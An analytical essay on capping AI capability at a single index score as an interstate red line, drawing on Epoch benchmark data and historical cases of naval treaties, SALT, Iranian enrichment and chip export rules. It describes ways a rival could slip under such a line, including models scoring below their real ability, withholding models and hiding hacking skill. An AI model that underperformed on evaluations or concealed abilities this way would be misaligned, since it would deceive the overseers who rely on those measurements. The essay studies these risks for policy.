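*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) argues that an overall score should reward balance across domains, because in people a severe deficit in one domain usually impairs the whole. The paper varies an exponent that controls how domain scores combine, and the choice of exponent can change the result greatly. GPT-5's ten domain scores have an ordinary average of 57, but their geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together, is 0 because one of them is 0.

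A, by contrast, should care about the highest score in a dangerous field and much less about balance, because a system that remembers nothing between sessions could still shut down a power grid. GPT-5 scored 10 out of 10 in its strongest domain, so the same profile can yield 0, 57 or 100, depending on whether the measure stresses the weakest domain, the average or the strongest domain.

### Cyber and general scores in 2026

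The general ECI contains almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, so Epoch AI built a separate Cyber ECI, which adds 34 of them (Epoch AI, *Domain-specific ECI*). Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) used an earlier version with about 15 benchmarks. It found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, released to selected organisations in April 2026, was about 7 months ahead of the cyber trend since early 2025 (90 percent interval 3 to 13 months). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (interval 1 to 5 months).

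The general index showed no such jump. Epoch found that the highest score on the index had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. GPT-5.5 scored 158.7, about 1.5 points below the trend for its release date. That shortfall equals roughly five weeks of progress and is within the margin of error. GPT-5.5 was therefore ahead of the trend in cyber skill but, if anything, slightly behind it in general ability. Claude Fable 5, which set a new record in June 2026, was only half a point above the trend.

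If the red line had been set on the general index, A could not have checked Mythos Preview against it, because Epoch gives an early version of the model a cyber score but no general score.

Epoch scales the Cyber ECI to rise at the same overall pace as the general index. The Cyber ECI can show a sudden jump in one model, but if cyber skill had been improving faster than general ability for years, the scaling would hide the difference.

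Cyber skill may not be a single quantity either. Epoch distinguished finding a weakness in software from developing an exploit, which turns that weakness into a working attack. Mythos Preview was clearly a large advance in exploit development, but its improvement at finding weaknesses was less clear. It found only one confirmed vulnerability, of low severity, in curl, a heavily checked piece of software. AISLE, a start-up, claimed that even some small open models could recognise several of the vulnerabilities Anthropic had used to showcase Mythos Preview. If AISLE is right, a system far below A's threshold could already help attackers find weaknesses.

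GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, shows how uneven a single generation can be. The figures below, from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, compare the model with the company's previous leading model in cyber tasks.

| Test | What it covers | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (June–August 2026) | Exploiting recent software flaws | 5.5% | 39.0% |
| SRE-Bench | Working out what compiled software does | 55.9% | 88.0% |
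| Terminal-Bench Science 0.1 | Scientific work on a computer | 22.4% | 64.6% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2) | Research-level mathematics | 83.0% | 97.6% |
| DeepSWE v1.1 | Software engineering | 72.7% | 74.1% |
| LifeSciBench | Life sciences | 59.9% | 60.3% |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v4.1.1 | General ability | 60.9 | 61.2 |

Astra's large gains extended beyond cyber exploits to scientific computing and hard mathematics, but it hardly improved in life sciences or on one of the coding tests. Its score on the Artificial Analysis index, another combined measure of general ability, rose by only 0.3 points.

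Even if general ability is a real quantity, two indexes meant to measure it can rank systems differently. In September, Epoch gave Astra a score of 167 on its index, the ECI. That was the highest score at the time and about 6 points above GPT-5.6 Sol, a gap equal to five months of progress at the usual rate. Epoch had scored Claude Fable 5 at 162.5 and Claude Opus 5 at 161.6. But in OpenAI's own table, both Claude models were ahead of Astra on the Artificial Analysis index. They were also ahead on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many academic fields, where Astra scored 57.2 percent with tools and three Claude models scored between 63.6 and 65.0 percent.

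These rankings change quickly. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* puts Astra's successor 5.5 points ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multistep professional work.

### A margin for accidental differences

Since the developers behind these scores had little reason to separate the abilities, the results show only how far abilities drift apart by accident.

A could set its line lower to allow for cyber skill that runs ahead of its trend. Epoch's interval for Mythos Preview's lead over that trend goes up to 13 months, which corresponds to about 15 points on the general index. If A feared the cyber skill that normally comes with a general score of 160, it would have to draw its line at about 145. On Epoch's trend, the best general score passed 145 in April 2025 and 160 in April 2026, so A would have had to threaten B a year before the danger was expected. A margin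 based on one unusual model is also only a rough guide to how far the next one might run ahead.

Past scores give no such margin for deliberate specialisation, which is a case of extremal Goodhart.

### How far B could specialise

AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best players of the board game Go, is an extreme example of narrow ability. As Epoch noted when it described the contingent world, AlphaGo was superhuman at Go and useless for anything else. Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so a program can learn it by playing itself. Breaking into networks requires reading documentation, writing code and adapting to unfamiliar software. An AI system can practise some of this with automatic feedback on whether it succeeded, but it probably needs more general ability than a Go program does.

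Coding models are a closer comparison, since programming is part of intrusion. Epoch warns that highly specialised models may have low ECI values even if they are very capable in their field. The scores Epoch published in September 2026 allow a comparison of early coding models with general models of similar size and date. The number in most of the names is the model's size in billions of parameters.

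| Coding model | ECI | General model | ECI | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Coder 33B (November 2023) | 95.6 | Yi-34B (November 2023) | 117.0 | 21 |
| StarCoder 2 7B (February 2024) | 92.8 | Gemma 7B (February 2024) | 111.6 | 19 |
| CodeQwen1.5-7B (April 2024) | 94.1 | Llama 3-8B (April 2024) | 116.3 | 22 |

In each pair, the 90 percent intervals do not overlap. The models came from different developers, who used different data and methods, so specialisation may not explain the whole gap. But 20 points is a large difference on this scale, equal to that between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

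The gap seems to have disappeared since then. In February 2026 GPT-5.3 Codex, from a series that Epoch classes as specialised, had the highest general score of any model, 156.2. Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 Code scored 150.5 in June, almost the same as the general Kimi K2.6 in April. One possible reason is that developers now build coding models on top of strong general ones. Another is that benchmarks now contain more coding and computer work, so skill at coding raises the general score directly. Either way, today's specialised coding models are not evidence that a model with a low general score can reach the frontier in a narrow field.

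B may be able to lose some of the points it needs to lose without giving up much real ability. Epoch notes that developers can optimise their models for particular benchmarks, which makes the index overestimate those models. Suppose 5 of the 76 points that B's system scores come from practice on tasks very similar to the tests. B could leave out that practice next time and score 71 with hardly any loss of real ability. It would then have nine points of room below the threshold instead of four.

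Lowering the score further would hurt B more, because B would have to give up abilities that an intruder might use. Removing poetry or medicine from the training data would presumably do little harm to intrusion skill, but removing programming would do a great deal. The index in the example tests mathematics, programming and science, so B's best option would probably be to keep programming and drop the other two. In the multitask model, this would work if the efforts are substitutes or independent, and it would fail if mathematics and science make intrusion work easier.

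### An experiment that would settle the question

Epoch suggested a test to distinguish the deep world from the contingent one. Researchers would find a benchmark that measures something unusual, check that its questions had not leaked into training data, and see whether scores on it followed the general dimension. Epoch noted that outsiders do not know what developers trained on, so they cannot tell what counts as unusual. The test is also limited for A, because it would show whether ability spreads to new tasks by itself but not whether a developer could stop it from spreading.

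A would learn more from an experiment in which developers try to improve intrusion ability while keeping the index score down. Several teams would get the same computing power and try to build the best intrusion system they can in a simulated network. One team would have no restrictions, and the others would have to keep their systems under index scores of, say, 76, 70 and 60. If the unrestricted system scored 84 on the index and succeeded in 60 percent of its attacks, and the best system under 76 still succeeded in 58 percent, A's line would barely restrain B. If success fell to 20 percent, the line would restrain B even though the index contains no intrusion test.

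The attacks would have to use recently discovered flaws that the systems could not have seen in training. OpenAI took a similar precaution with Astra by building a version of ExploitBench from vulnerabilities of the previous three months. The researchers would also have to check whether a low mathematics score was genuine. They could give each finished system a small amount of extra mathematics training. If its score rose sharply, the system had kept the ability but was not showing it.

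The teams should also record the highest index score their systems reach at any stage. A team might train a general system that scores 84, use it to produce a strong intruder and then remove the mathematical ability. The finished system would comply with A's line, but B would have crossed the line while building it, and A might have had a chance to notice. A would have no such chance if a team could build an equally good intruder without ever going above 76.

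One run would not be enough, because the answer may change with the size of the model and with better training methods. The experiment would also produce the kind of system A fears, and if it succeeded, B could learn how to build one from a published account. A might prefer to keep the result secret, but then its allies would have to trust its claim that the line was still worth defending.

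## What states and firms did when one number was capped

Nobody appears to have run such an experiment on AI, but governments have capped single numbers in other fields, with documented results. The four cases here are limits on battleship tonnage, missile launchers, enriched uranium and chip performance. Only the uranium limit was a red line, backed by a threat of force. The naval and missile limits were set by treaty, and the chip limit was an export rule that the US government imposed on American companies.

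### Battleships and cruisers, 1922 to 1930

In 1921 Britain, the United States and Japan were all building costly capital ships (battleships and battle cruisers). The Washington Naval Treaty of February 1922 stopped this race by capping the total tonnage of each fleet's capital ships. The official text, the UK Foreign Office's *Treaty Between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States* (1924), sets the caps at 525,000 tons each for the United States and the British Empire, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy.

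Cruisers, the smaller, faster ships that scouted for the fleet and protected or attacked merchant shipping, had no such total. A country could build as many as it liked if each stayed within 10,000 tons and carried no gun larger than 8 inches. The negotiators had considered an overall cap, but Britain wanted about 70 cruisers to police its empire, far more than the United States or Japan would accept. Naval Gazing (2018), a blog on naval history, traces the size limit to Britain's existing Hawkins class.

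Navies then built cruisers right up to the limit. In *On the General Board of the Navy, Admiral Hilary Jones*, Braisted (1991) counted thirteen 10,000-ton cruisers with 8-inch guns under construction for the British Empire in 1927, and eight under construction or planned for Japan. The United States had authorised eight but started only two. By February 1929 it had 23 built, under construction or authorised.

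In a February 1927 message to Congress, reproduced in the U.S. State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in France*, President Calvin Coolidge called it "only to be expected" that competition would sooner or later move to the ships the treaty left unlimited. But he did not believe that it had done so yet.

The new cruisers owed more to the treaty than to any military need. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Treaty Cruisers* (1931) criticized the conference for creating a type that no navy could do without, although European navies had seen no need for it in the First World War. The ships were too slow to catch the fastest light cruisers and too weak to fight battleships. Navies wanted them because they were the biggest the treaty allowed and because other navies had them.

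The three main naval powers tried and failed to agree on a limit for cruisers at Geneva in 1927. The United States proposed capping total cruiser tonnage at up to 300,000 tons each for itself and Britain, but the British wanted 70 to 75 cruisers, or about 600,000 tons. The talks also revealed that Britain had measured its capital ships, which were already capped, in "legend" tons instead of the treaty's standard tons. By the standard measure, they came to some 604,000 tons.

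Two years later the Americans suggested a "yardstick", a formula that would combine a cruiser's tonnage, age and gun size into a single value. Admiral Hilary Jones, the US Navy's leading authority on naval limits, rated a 6-inch gun at 0.96 of an 8-inch gun because the smaller gun fired faster. He thought a cruiser kept 60 percent of its value at the end of its twenty-year life, while the Navy's General Board, a panel of senior officers, said 50 percent. The Board objected that such factors were subjective, and the same objection applies to the weights in an AI capability index.

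The London treaty of April 1930, transcribed in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, divided cruisers by gun size and capped the total tonnage of each kind, but did not contain the formula. It also limited the number of heavy cruisers, those with guns above 6.1 inches, to 18 for the United States, 15 for the British Commonwealth and 12 for Japan.

The United States could give up any of its last three heavy cruisers in exchange for 15,166 tons of lighter ones. The negotiators apparently chose this rate to bring total American cruiser tonnage up to the British limit, whatever the ships were worth in battle. If the United States made all three exchanges, its cruisers would total 338,998 tons, two tons short of Britain's 339,000. By Jones's gun factor alone, a 10,000-ton heavy cruiser would have been worth only about 10,400 tons of light cruisers.

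The London limits did restrain building. The First Lord of the Admiralty told Parliament that Britain had dropped three planned heavy cruisers and Japan had stayed at twelve, according to a news report in Papers Past, a New Zealand newspaper archive. But the limits left a new gap, because a cruiser with 6.1-inch guns could still be very large. In 1931 Japan laid down the first of its four Mogami-class cruisers, each with fifteen 6.1-inch guns. Japan replaced these guns with 8-inch ones at the end of the decade, after the treaties had expired.

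The navies limited by the 1922 treaty probably replaced much less tonnage than they gave up. Arms Control Wonk (2012), a blog on arms control, seems to overstate the case when it argues that the treaty merely redirected the competition into heavy cruisers and submarines, and calls the ten-year pause in battleship building a fiction. By the blog's own figures, the United States, Britain and Japan gave up 1,777,000 tons of capital ships, and the London treaty later allowed them 435,200 tons of heavy cruisers, about a quarter as much. Submarines and smaller ships would raise that share, and a ton of cruiser is not equivalent to a ton of battleship.

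### Launchers and warheads, 1972

The United States and the Soviet Union signed a five-year Interim Agreement in May 1972, after the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I). It froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles, which on land were mostly silos. According to the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*, the United States could keep its 1,054 silos and the Soviet Union its 1,618. The agreement also capped submarine launch tubes at 710 for the United States and 950 for the Soviet Union. Each side was below its submarine cap and could reach it only by retiring older launchers.

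The agreement also prohibited converting silos for light missiles into silos for heavy ones, but it did not limit how many warheads a missile could carry (*1972 SALT I*, 1972). It did not cover mobile land-based missiles either. The Soviet delegation argued that a freeze should not apply to them because neither side had any, while the Americans wanted a ban because such missiles would be hard to verify. According to the Aerospace Corporation (2021), the United States settled for a formal statement that it would consider their deployment inconsistent with the agreement's objectives.

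Both countries then fitted missiles with MIRVs (multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles), which let one missile deliver several warheads to different targets. The United States was putting three warheads on each of 550 Minuteman missiles and leaving one on each of the other 450, for a total of 2,100 warheads in the same number of silos. *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), American briefing notes from the month of the agreement, gave about the same total and described it as doubling the effective size of the Minuteman force. The Soviet Union began deploying MIRVs in the mid-1970s.

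But the United States had successfully tested MIRVs before the talks began in late 1969, so they were not a response to the cap. It was about five years ahead of the Soviet Union, and *SALT Treaties* gives this as the reason the agreement did not restrict them. The briefing notes also said that the United States had no plans for more land-based launchers, while the Soviet Union had been adding about 200 land-based missiles a year, according to Russian Life (2007). The United States had therefore agreed to cap launchers, which it wasn't building, and kept its MIRV programme, in which it led.

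The two governments returned to the gap at Vladivostok in November 1974. They agreed in outline that each side could have 2,400 missiles and heavy bombers, of which 1,320 could carry MIRVs, according to the Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*. The agreement still did not limit the number of warheads on each missile. 1,320 missiles would carry 3,960 warheads with three each and 13,200 with ten each. The SALT II treaty of 1979 did cap the number on each land-based missile, but the US Senate never ratified it.

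By then MIRVs had become an American worry. An attacker that assigns two warheads to each enemy silo uses up two single-warhead missiles for every missile it destroys, but one missile carrying ten warheads can destroy five. Lebovic describes how critics of SALT II warned of a "window of vulnerability" in the early 1980s, when Soviet warheads could threaten a much smaller number of American land-based missiles. Lebovic thought the United States had more than enough other weapons to retaliate. Still, the warheads had made a first strike more tempting than extra single-warhead missiles would have. As in the earlier multitask example, even a partial substitute can leave a state worse off.

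### Uranium enriched to 20 percent, 2012 and 2013

On 27 September 2012, Netanyahu told the UN General Assembly that Iran must not accumulate enough uranium enriched to about 20 percent to make one bomb after further enrichment. Analysts commonly put that amount at about 240 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges enrich. Iran could still install more centrifuges and keep 20 percent uranium in other chemical forms without crossing this threshold.

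Two weeks later, Singh (2012) of the Washington Institute, a Middle East policy think tank, described in *Defining Our Red Lines* how Iran might use that freedom. It could slow the growth of its stock by converting some of the uranium gas into fuel for a research reactor in Tehran. It could keep collecting low-enriched uranium while improving its centrifuges, so that it could later make a bomb faster. Or it could produce small batches of more highly enriched uranium without first collecting enough 20 percent enriched uranium for a bomb. Singh therefore wanted several red lines, including ones on centrifuges and inspectors' access.

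Iran did much of what he described. According to quarterly reports by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, Iran's stock of uranium gas enriched to 20 percent grew from about 135 kilograms in November 2012 to about 196 kilograms a year later. By then Iran had produced more than 400 kilograms, but it had converted much of the rest to oxide.

Over the same year, the number of first-generation centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's main enrichment plant, rose from about 10,400 to 15,400. Iran also installed about 1,000 of a newer model, the IR-2m. If each IR-2m could enrich as much as four older machines, the plant's installed capacity nearly doubled. With every machine running, a given amount of enrichment would have taken about half as long. But Iran had not yet fed uranium into the IR-2m machines, and many of the older ones were idle too.

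It is hard to say how much of this the red line caused. By August 2012, a month before the speech, Iran had fed about half of its 20 percent enriched uranium into conversion. Singh observed that Iran had long moved ahead quickly during lulls in negotiations, then returned to talks to reduce the pressure. The Israeli threat may have strengthened this habit, but Iran also wanted the reactor fuel.

Conversion also did not remove the danger for good, because Iran could turn the oxide back into gas. Lebovic noted that in April 2015 Iran had still not agreed to export its uranium or to convert it in a way that would prevent reuse. But conversion did lengthen the time Iran would have needed for a bomb, which was part of what Netanyahu wanted.

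In November 2013 the United States and five other powers responded with an interim deal with Iran that restricted much of what the red line had not. According to Lebovic, the deal required Iran to stop installing centrifuges, cap its production of low-enriched uranium, stop work on a heavy-water reactor, reduce its stock of uranium enriched to 20 percent and admit inspectors daily. Netanyahu called the deal a historic mistake.

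### Chips built to fit the rule, 2022 to 2026

On 7 October 2022, the US Commerce Department restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China. A chip needed a licence if it met two thresholds at once. The first was a processing performance of 4,800, calculated by multiplying trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. The second was an interconnect speed, the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips, of 600 gigabytes per second. A chip could therefore exceed one threshold by any amount without needing a licence, as long as it stayed below the other.

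Nvidia took advantage of this within weeks. It slowed the interconnect of its A100 to 400 gigabytes per second and sold the result in China as the A800. In 2023 it did the same to its newer H100, producing the H800. Neither chip lost any processing performance. The figures below are rounded and describe the data-centre versions.

| Chip | Processing performance | Interconnect (gigabytes per second) | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) |
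|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 5,000 | 600 | 2.0 |
| A800 | 5,000 | 400 | 2.0 |
| H100 | 15,800 | 900 | 3.4 |
| H800 | 15,800 | 400 | 3.4 |
| H20 | 2,370 | 900 | 4.0 |
| H200 | 15,800 | 900 | 4.8 |

The slower interconnect mattered because thousands of chips must exchange results constantly during a large training run. Chinese developers partly compensated in software. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, which Nvidia had adapted to the rule, and set aside part of each chip to manage communication. It also limited how many machines had to exchange data at each step.

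In October 2023 the Commerce Department dropped the interconnect test, which brought the A800 and H800 under export controls. It kept the processing performance threshold of 4,800 and added a test for performance density, which is processing performance divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without the density test, a buyer could have assembled the same computing power from many small, efficient chips. A lower tier covered chips with a performance of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a performance of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2.

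Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a performance of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9. Its performance was 1 percent below the threshold in the lower tier's first test, and its density was 9 percent below the threshold in the second. The H20 had only about 15 percent of the H100's processing performance, but the 2023 rule did not limit interconnect speed or memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip reads its own memory. The H20 regained the full interconnect speed and had higher memory bandwidth than the H100.

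Memory bandwidth matters most when a chip runs a finished model. To generate each token, roughly a word or part of one, the chip must read the whole model from memory. The H100 can read a 70-gigabyte model about 48 times a second and the H20 about 57 times, so the H20 can serve a single user slightly faster. When a chip serves many users at once, it can use each reading for all of them, and the H100's extra processing performance becomes valuable. The H20 was therefore a poor substitute for the H100 in training large models but a good one for some uses of finished models.

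In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell China the H20 or any other chip that matched the H20's memory or interconnect bandwidth. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion, mostly for unsold chips and materials. In July the government said it would grant the licences, and in August it agreed to do so in return for 15 percent of the revenue. By then the Chinese government was discouraging Chinese companies from buying the H20.

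In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow sales to China of the H200, a much stronger chip than the H20. A Commerce Department rule of January 2026 replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for chips with a processing performance below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6.5 terabytes per second. The rule took account of memory bandwidth, which had made the H20 attractive, but it also made chips far more powerful than the H20 eligible for sale, so Nvidia no longer needed to weaken a chip as drastically to reach the Chinese market. The American steps of November 2026 on overseas data centres dealt with a different route.

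### Whether the caps held

States and firms mostly stayed within the caps. Coolidge told Congress in 1927 that the signatories had faithfully kept their obligations under the Washington treaty. The silo freeze broadly held, Iran kept less than one bomb's worth of uranium gas enriched to 20 percent, and Nvidia's chips for China met the specifications in force when it designed them. Exceptions included Britain's uncounted tonnage and the smuggling of restricted chips into China.

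Single-metric limits remained useful even when rivals worked around them, because the substitutes were usually worse than what the rivals had wanted. Japan had wanted more battleships, and Chinese laboratories had wanted H100s. Despite its complaints, *Treaty Cruisers* conceded that the new cruisers were essentially defensive and used up tonnage that navies could otherwise have put into ships for raiding commerce.

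Some substitutes would have appeared without a cap. The United States had MIRVs before it had an agreement, and Iran was converting uranium before Netanyahu spoke. Designs that sit just inside a limit are better evidence that the limit shaped them. It is hard to explain otherwise why many navies built to exactly 10,000 tons and 8 inches, or why a chip fell 1 percent below a licensing threshold. Likewise, if several of State B's laboratories reported scores of 78 or 79 and none reported 81, State A would have reason to suspect that they were building or testing to stay just under the line.

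The chip case is the clearest example of a response to a threshold, but it is a weak guide to how a rival state would behave. Nvidia wanted revenue from China, not to defeat the policy for its own sake. It was also subject to American law, so Washington could stop a product with a letter. A state has no such power over a rival's laboratories, and the rival might accept large financial losses for a military advantage that no company would pay for.

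The treaties also differ from a red line because their signatories agreed to the limits expecting something in return, such as savings or restraint by the other side. B would get only A's promise to leave it alone, so it might search harder for gaps than the signatories did. Iran is the only one of the four cases in which a unilateral threat backed the limit, and the effect of that threat is uncertain.

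### How long the gaps stayed open

The limiting side eventually noticed the gap in every case, but fixing it took time. The navies took eight years after the Washington treaty to agree on a general limit on cruisers. After SALT I, even an outline agreement on MIRVs took two and a half years. About fourteen months passed between Netanyahu's speech and the interim deal with Iran. The Commerce Department replaced its interconnect test after a year and then took another eighteen months to require a licence for the H20.

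AI can advance a lot in a year, so a government that corrected its metric as quickly as the Commerce Department did in 2023 could still be too late to stop a rival from developing a dangerous ability that the metric didn't capture. Each correction would also weaken B's trust in A's assurance.

These four cases cannot show how often a capped party finds a way around a number, because they are well known for their gaps, and a limit that nobody worked around would be less likely to attract attention. Estimating the frequency would require a list of numerical limits compiled without regard to how they turned out, like Altman's list of territorial seizures. No such list seems to exist for limits on weapons or technology.

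The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. According to Lebovic, critics expected the Soviet Union to hide some of the missiles or to aim longer-range ones at the same targets. The treaty provided for on-site inspections, and a second treaty four years later reduced the longer-range missiles.

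## Who chooses and runs the test

Inspectors under the 1987 missile treaty could visit a base and count what they found. An AI score doesn't exist until someone tests a system, and the result depends on choices that people make along the way. Someone has to decide:

- which benchmarks count, and in which versions
- who runs them, which could be the developer, a private company, a government institute or an international body
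- which model takes the test
- how much effort goes into drawing out the model's abilities, such as giving it tools or several attempts
- when the test takes place

B can influence the score by controlling any one of these. On Epoch's trend of about 14 points a year, holding the test six months early would by itself lower the result by about 7 points. A model can also score below its real ability, even on a test that looks fair from the outside.

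Governments have already influenced other numbers that mattered to them, and AI developers have influenced their own test results.

### China's place in a World Bank ranking

The World Bank's annual Doing Business report ranked countries by how easy their regulations made it to run a company. After the Bank found irregularities in the data, it hired the law firm WilmerHale in January 2021 to find out what had caused them. *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (Machen, Jones and colleagues, 2021) drew on 80,000 documents and interviews with more than three dozen current and former employees.

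China had ranked 78th in the 2017 edition. From May 2017, senior Chinese officials repeatedly told the Bank's leaders that the ranking did not reflect the country's reforms. The final draft of the 2018 edition put China at 85th, because countries with similar scores had improved more. The Bank was negotiating an increase in its capital at the time and expected China to play a key role.

Aides to Jim Yong Kim, the Bank's president, asked the team to calculate China's score with Hong Kong's data included. China would have risen to 70th, but Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive, ruled this out for political reasons. The team also considered using only the better of Beijing's and Shanghai's results, but the same change would have raised China's competitors. A small group of managers then looked for data points that were open to reasonable question and that they could change with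 little effect on other countries. They changed three, on starting a business, getting credit and paying taxes. This raised China's score by nearly a point, enough to return it to 78th place.

Machen and colleagues attributed the changes to pressure from Kim's aides and from Georgieva, but found no evidence that Kim had directly ordered them. Georgieva, by then head of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), rejected the findings about her role in an IMF statement (2021). The IMF's board said its own review "did not conclusively demonstrate" that she had played an improper role, as Kurtenbach reported in *IMF backs Kristalina Georgieva after report she had ranking data manipulated* (2021). The World Bank (2021) discontinued the ranking.

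The investigators did not accuse Chinese officials of anything improper. The officials had complained, as had those of other countries, and according to the investigators, the Bank's own leaders pushed for the changes because they wanted China's support. A government can therefore influence a score without tampering if the evaluator needs something from it. An AI testing institute that relied on B for funding or access to its models would have a similar reason to accommodate B. Outsiders would struggle to prove that it had done so, since each change could pass as an honest judgement.

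An evaluator can also push a score down. In the 2020 edition, according to Machen and colleagues, a senior official who distrusted Azerbaijan's government had the team leave out three of the country's reforms. He also brought forward a change of method after learning that it would lower Azerbaijan's score, though he maintained that the change made the report more accurate. If B suspected that A had friends at the testing institute, B would worry about a false crossing and have less reason to trust A's assurance.

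### Deficits under 3 percent

China wanted a higher place in the World Bank's ranking, whereas B wants to stay under A's limit. A closer parallel is the European Union's rule that a government's annual budget deficit should not exceed 3 percent of GDP. Von Hagen and Wolff (2006), in *What do deficits tell us about debt?*, tested whether governments had hidden borrowing to comply with it.

A government's debt should grow each year by the size of its deficit. Any difference is called a stock-flow adjustment. Suppose a government borrows €1 billion to support a loss-making railway. If it records the payment as a subsidy, the deficit and the debt both rise by €1 billion. If it records it as a purchase of shares, only the debt rises, and the adjustment is €1 billion.

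The data covered the 15 countries then in the EU, from 1980 to 2003. Up to 1997, the correlation between deficits and adjustments was −0.03, effectively zero. From 1998, when the EU's Stability and Growth Pact became binding, it was −0.53, so governments with smaller reported deficits tended to have larger adjustments. After controlling for differences between countries and for earlier debt growth, an extra 1 percent of GDP in adjustments was associated with a reported deficit 0.25 percentage points lower. The adjustments offset almost all of the change in the part of the deficit that came from the business cycle. Governments apparently used them most when a recession made it harder to cut the deficit.

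Some adjustments have innocent causes. Finland, for example, used budget surpluses to buy financial assets instead of paying off debt, which also produces a low deficit and a large adjustment. Von Hagen and Wolff therefore repeated the analysis without Finland, Sweden and Luxembourg, and the result held. They also found that adjustments grew more in countries whose debt was rising by over 3 percent of GDP a year, where the limit would matter most. The average adjustment rose from 2.19 to 2.99 percent of GDP in those countries and from 0.50 to 0.94 percent elsewhere. The data cover only six years under the pact, and a correlation cannot prove intent, but the timing makes an innocent explanation less likely.

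The limit may still have done some good. Excluding the adjustments, annual debt growth was almost 3 percent of GDP lower after 1998, though the pact was not the only thing that changed.

Governments could also argue openly about what counted toward the deficit. When Germany closed the agency that held former East German industry, the federal government took over its debt of 204 billion marks. The German statistical office wanted to include this debt in the deficit, but the finance minister, Theo Waigel, objected, and Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, agreed with him. In 1995, Germany's debt rose by over 6 percent of GDP more than its deficit.

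Researchers could detect the hidden borrowing because the EU also collected figures for debt. The EU had a debt limit too, but exceeding it hurt governments' political reputations less, so they had less reason to disguise their debt. A would likewise need a second measure that B had little reason to distort.

### Choosing which model to enter

Chatbot Arena, a public website started in 2023, ranks AI models by popular vote. A visitor types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) used two million of these comparisons and examined 243 models from 42 developers. It found that the site let a few large companies test many versions of a model in private and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions in one month before it released Llama 4. The site also did not guarantee that the version on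 the leaderboard was the one the public could use.

Choosing the best of 27 results raises a score even if the versions are all equally good. If each result has a random error with a standard deviation of three points, the best will be about six points too high on average. B could do the reverse and report only the lowest, as in the earlier example of four tests, but with 27 the effect is much larger. A system whose true level is 86 would score below 80 only about 2 percent of the time on a single test, but the lowest of 27 results would be below 80 almost half the time. (In practice the versions differ, so a company that picks the highest scorer probably also gets a somewhat better model.)

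Singh and colleagues recommended that the site publish every result permanently and limit each developer to, for example, three private versions at once. If B could choose the lowest of only three results, its 86-point system would score below 80 about 7 percent of the time. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the site. They began the study after the site seemed to show visitors one of Cohere's models less often than those of larger rivals. They disclosed this, but it is a reason to want an independent check of their findings.

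A's bigger problem is that B doesn't have to submit its best model. Laboratories usually have stronger models in development than the ones they have released, so a public score can understate the capability of a state's best model. If B's leading laboratory held back each model for four months, its public score would lag by about 5 points on Epoch's trend. A red line would give B a reason to hold models back for longer.

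*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests that other states might often infer a country's AI capability from its economy, because a country with powerful systems would want to use them widely. But it names AI development and cyber operations as two uses that may be difficult to detect. A fears both, and B could pursue either with a model it never released.

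### Questions that models had already seen

In the SWE-bench Verified benchmark, a model has to fix 500 real software faults from 12 public programming projects. OpenAI had experienced engineers check every problem before it published the set in 2024. Developers then used it widely to show progress in coding. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explained why the company had stopped reporting scores on it.

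OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems, worth about 6 points out of 100, that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, a correct answer needed a parameter that was missing from the problem text, and the model's reasoning used information about it from the software's release notes. OpenAI then had one of its models prompt three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each problem to check for memorized content. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem text for some tasks, so their training data included at least part of the test.

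The benchmark also had errors that lowered scores. Engineers reviewed 138 problems that an earlier model had often failed and found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4 percent), such as tests that rejected correct answers. The benchmark has 500 problems, so a model that solved all but those 82 would score about 84 percent. The best published score was 80.9 percent. The net effect of leaked questions, which had raised that score, and faulty ones, which had lowered it, was unknown. OpenAI has an interest in how its own models look, but Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, based on a separate review, also labels the benchmark "Flawed".

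None of this required cheating, because the projects are public and many developers train on public code. OpenAI acknowledged that leaks are hard to avoid. Under a red line, B would have a reason to keep leaked questions out of its training data and to skip practice on similar tasks.

### Looking strong and looking weak

B's companies want customers and investors to see high scores, while its government may want A to see low ones. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argued that it would be rational for a state threatened with sabotage to spread false information that understates its progress. But B might also want to look strong, to attract allies or convince A that it could retaliate.

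Whether B shows or hides an ability may depend on what the ability is. If B demonstrates that it can break into A's power grid, A can look for the weaknesses and repair them. B therefore has more reason to hide its skill at hacking than its skill at mathematics, which A can do little to counter.

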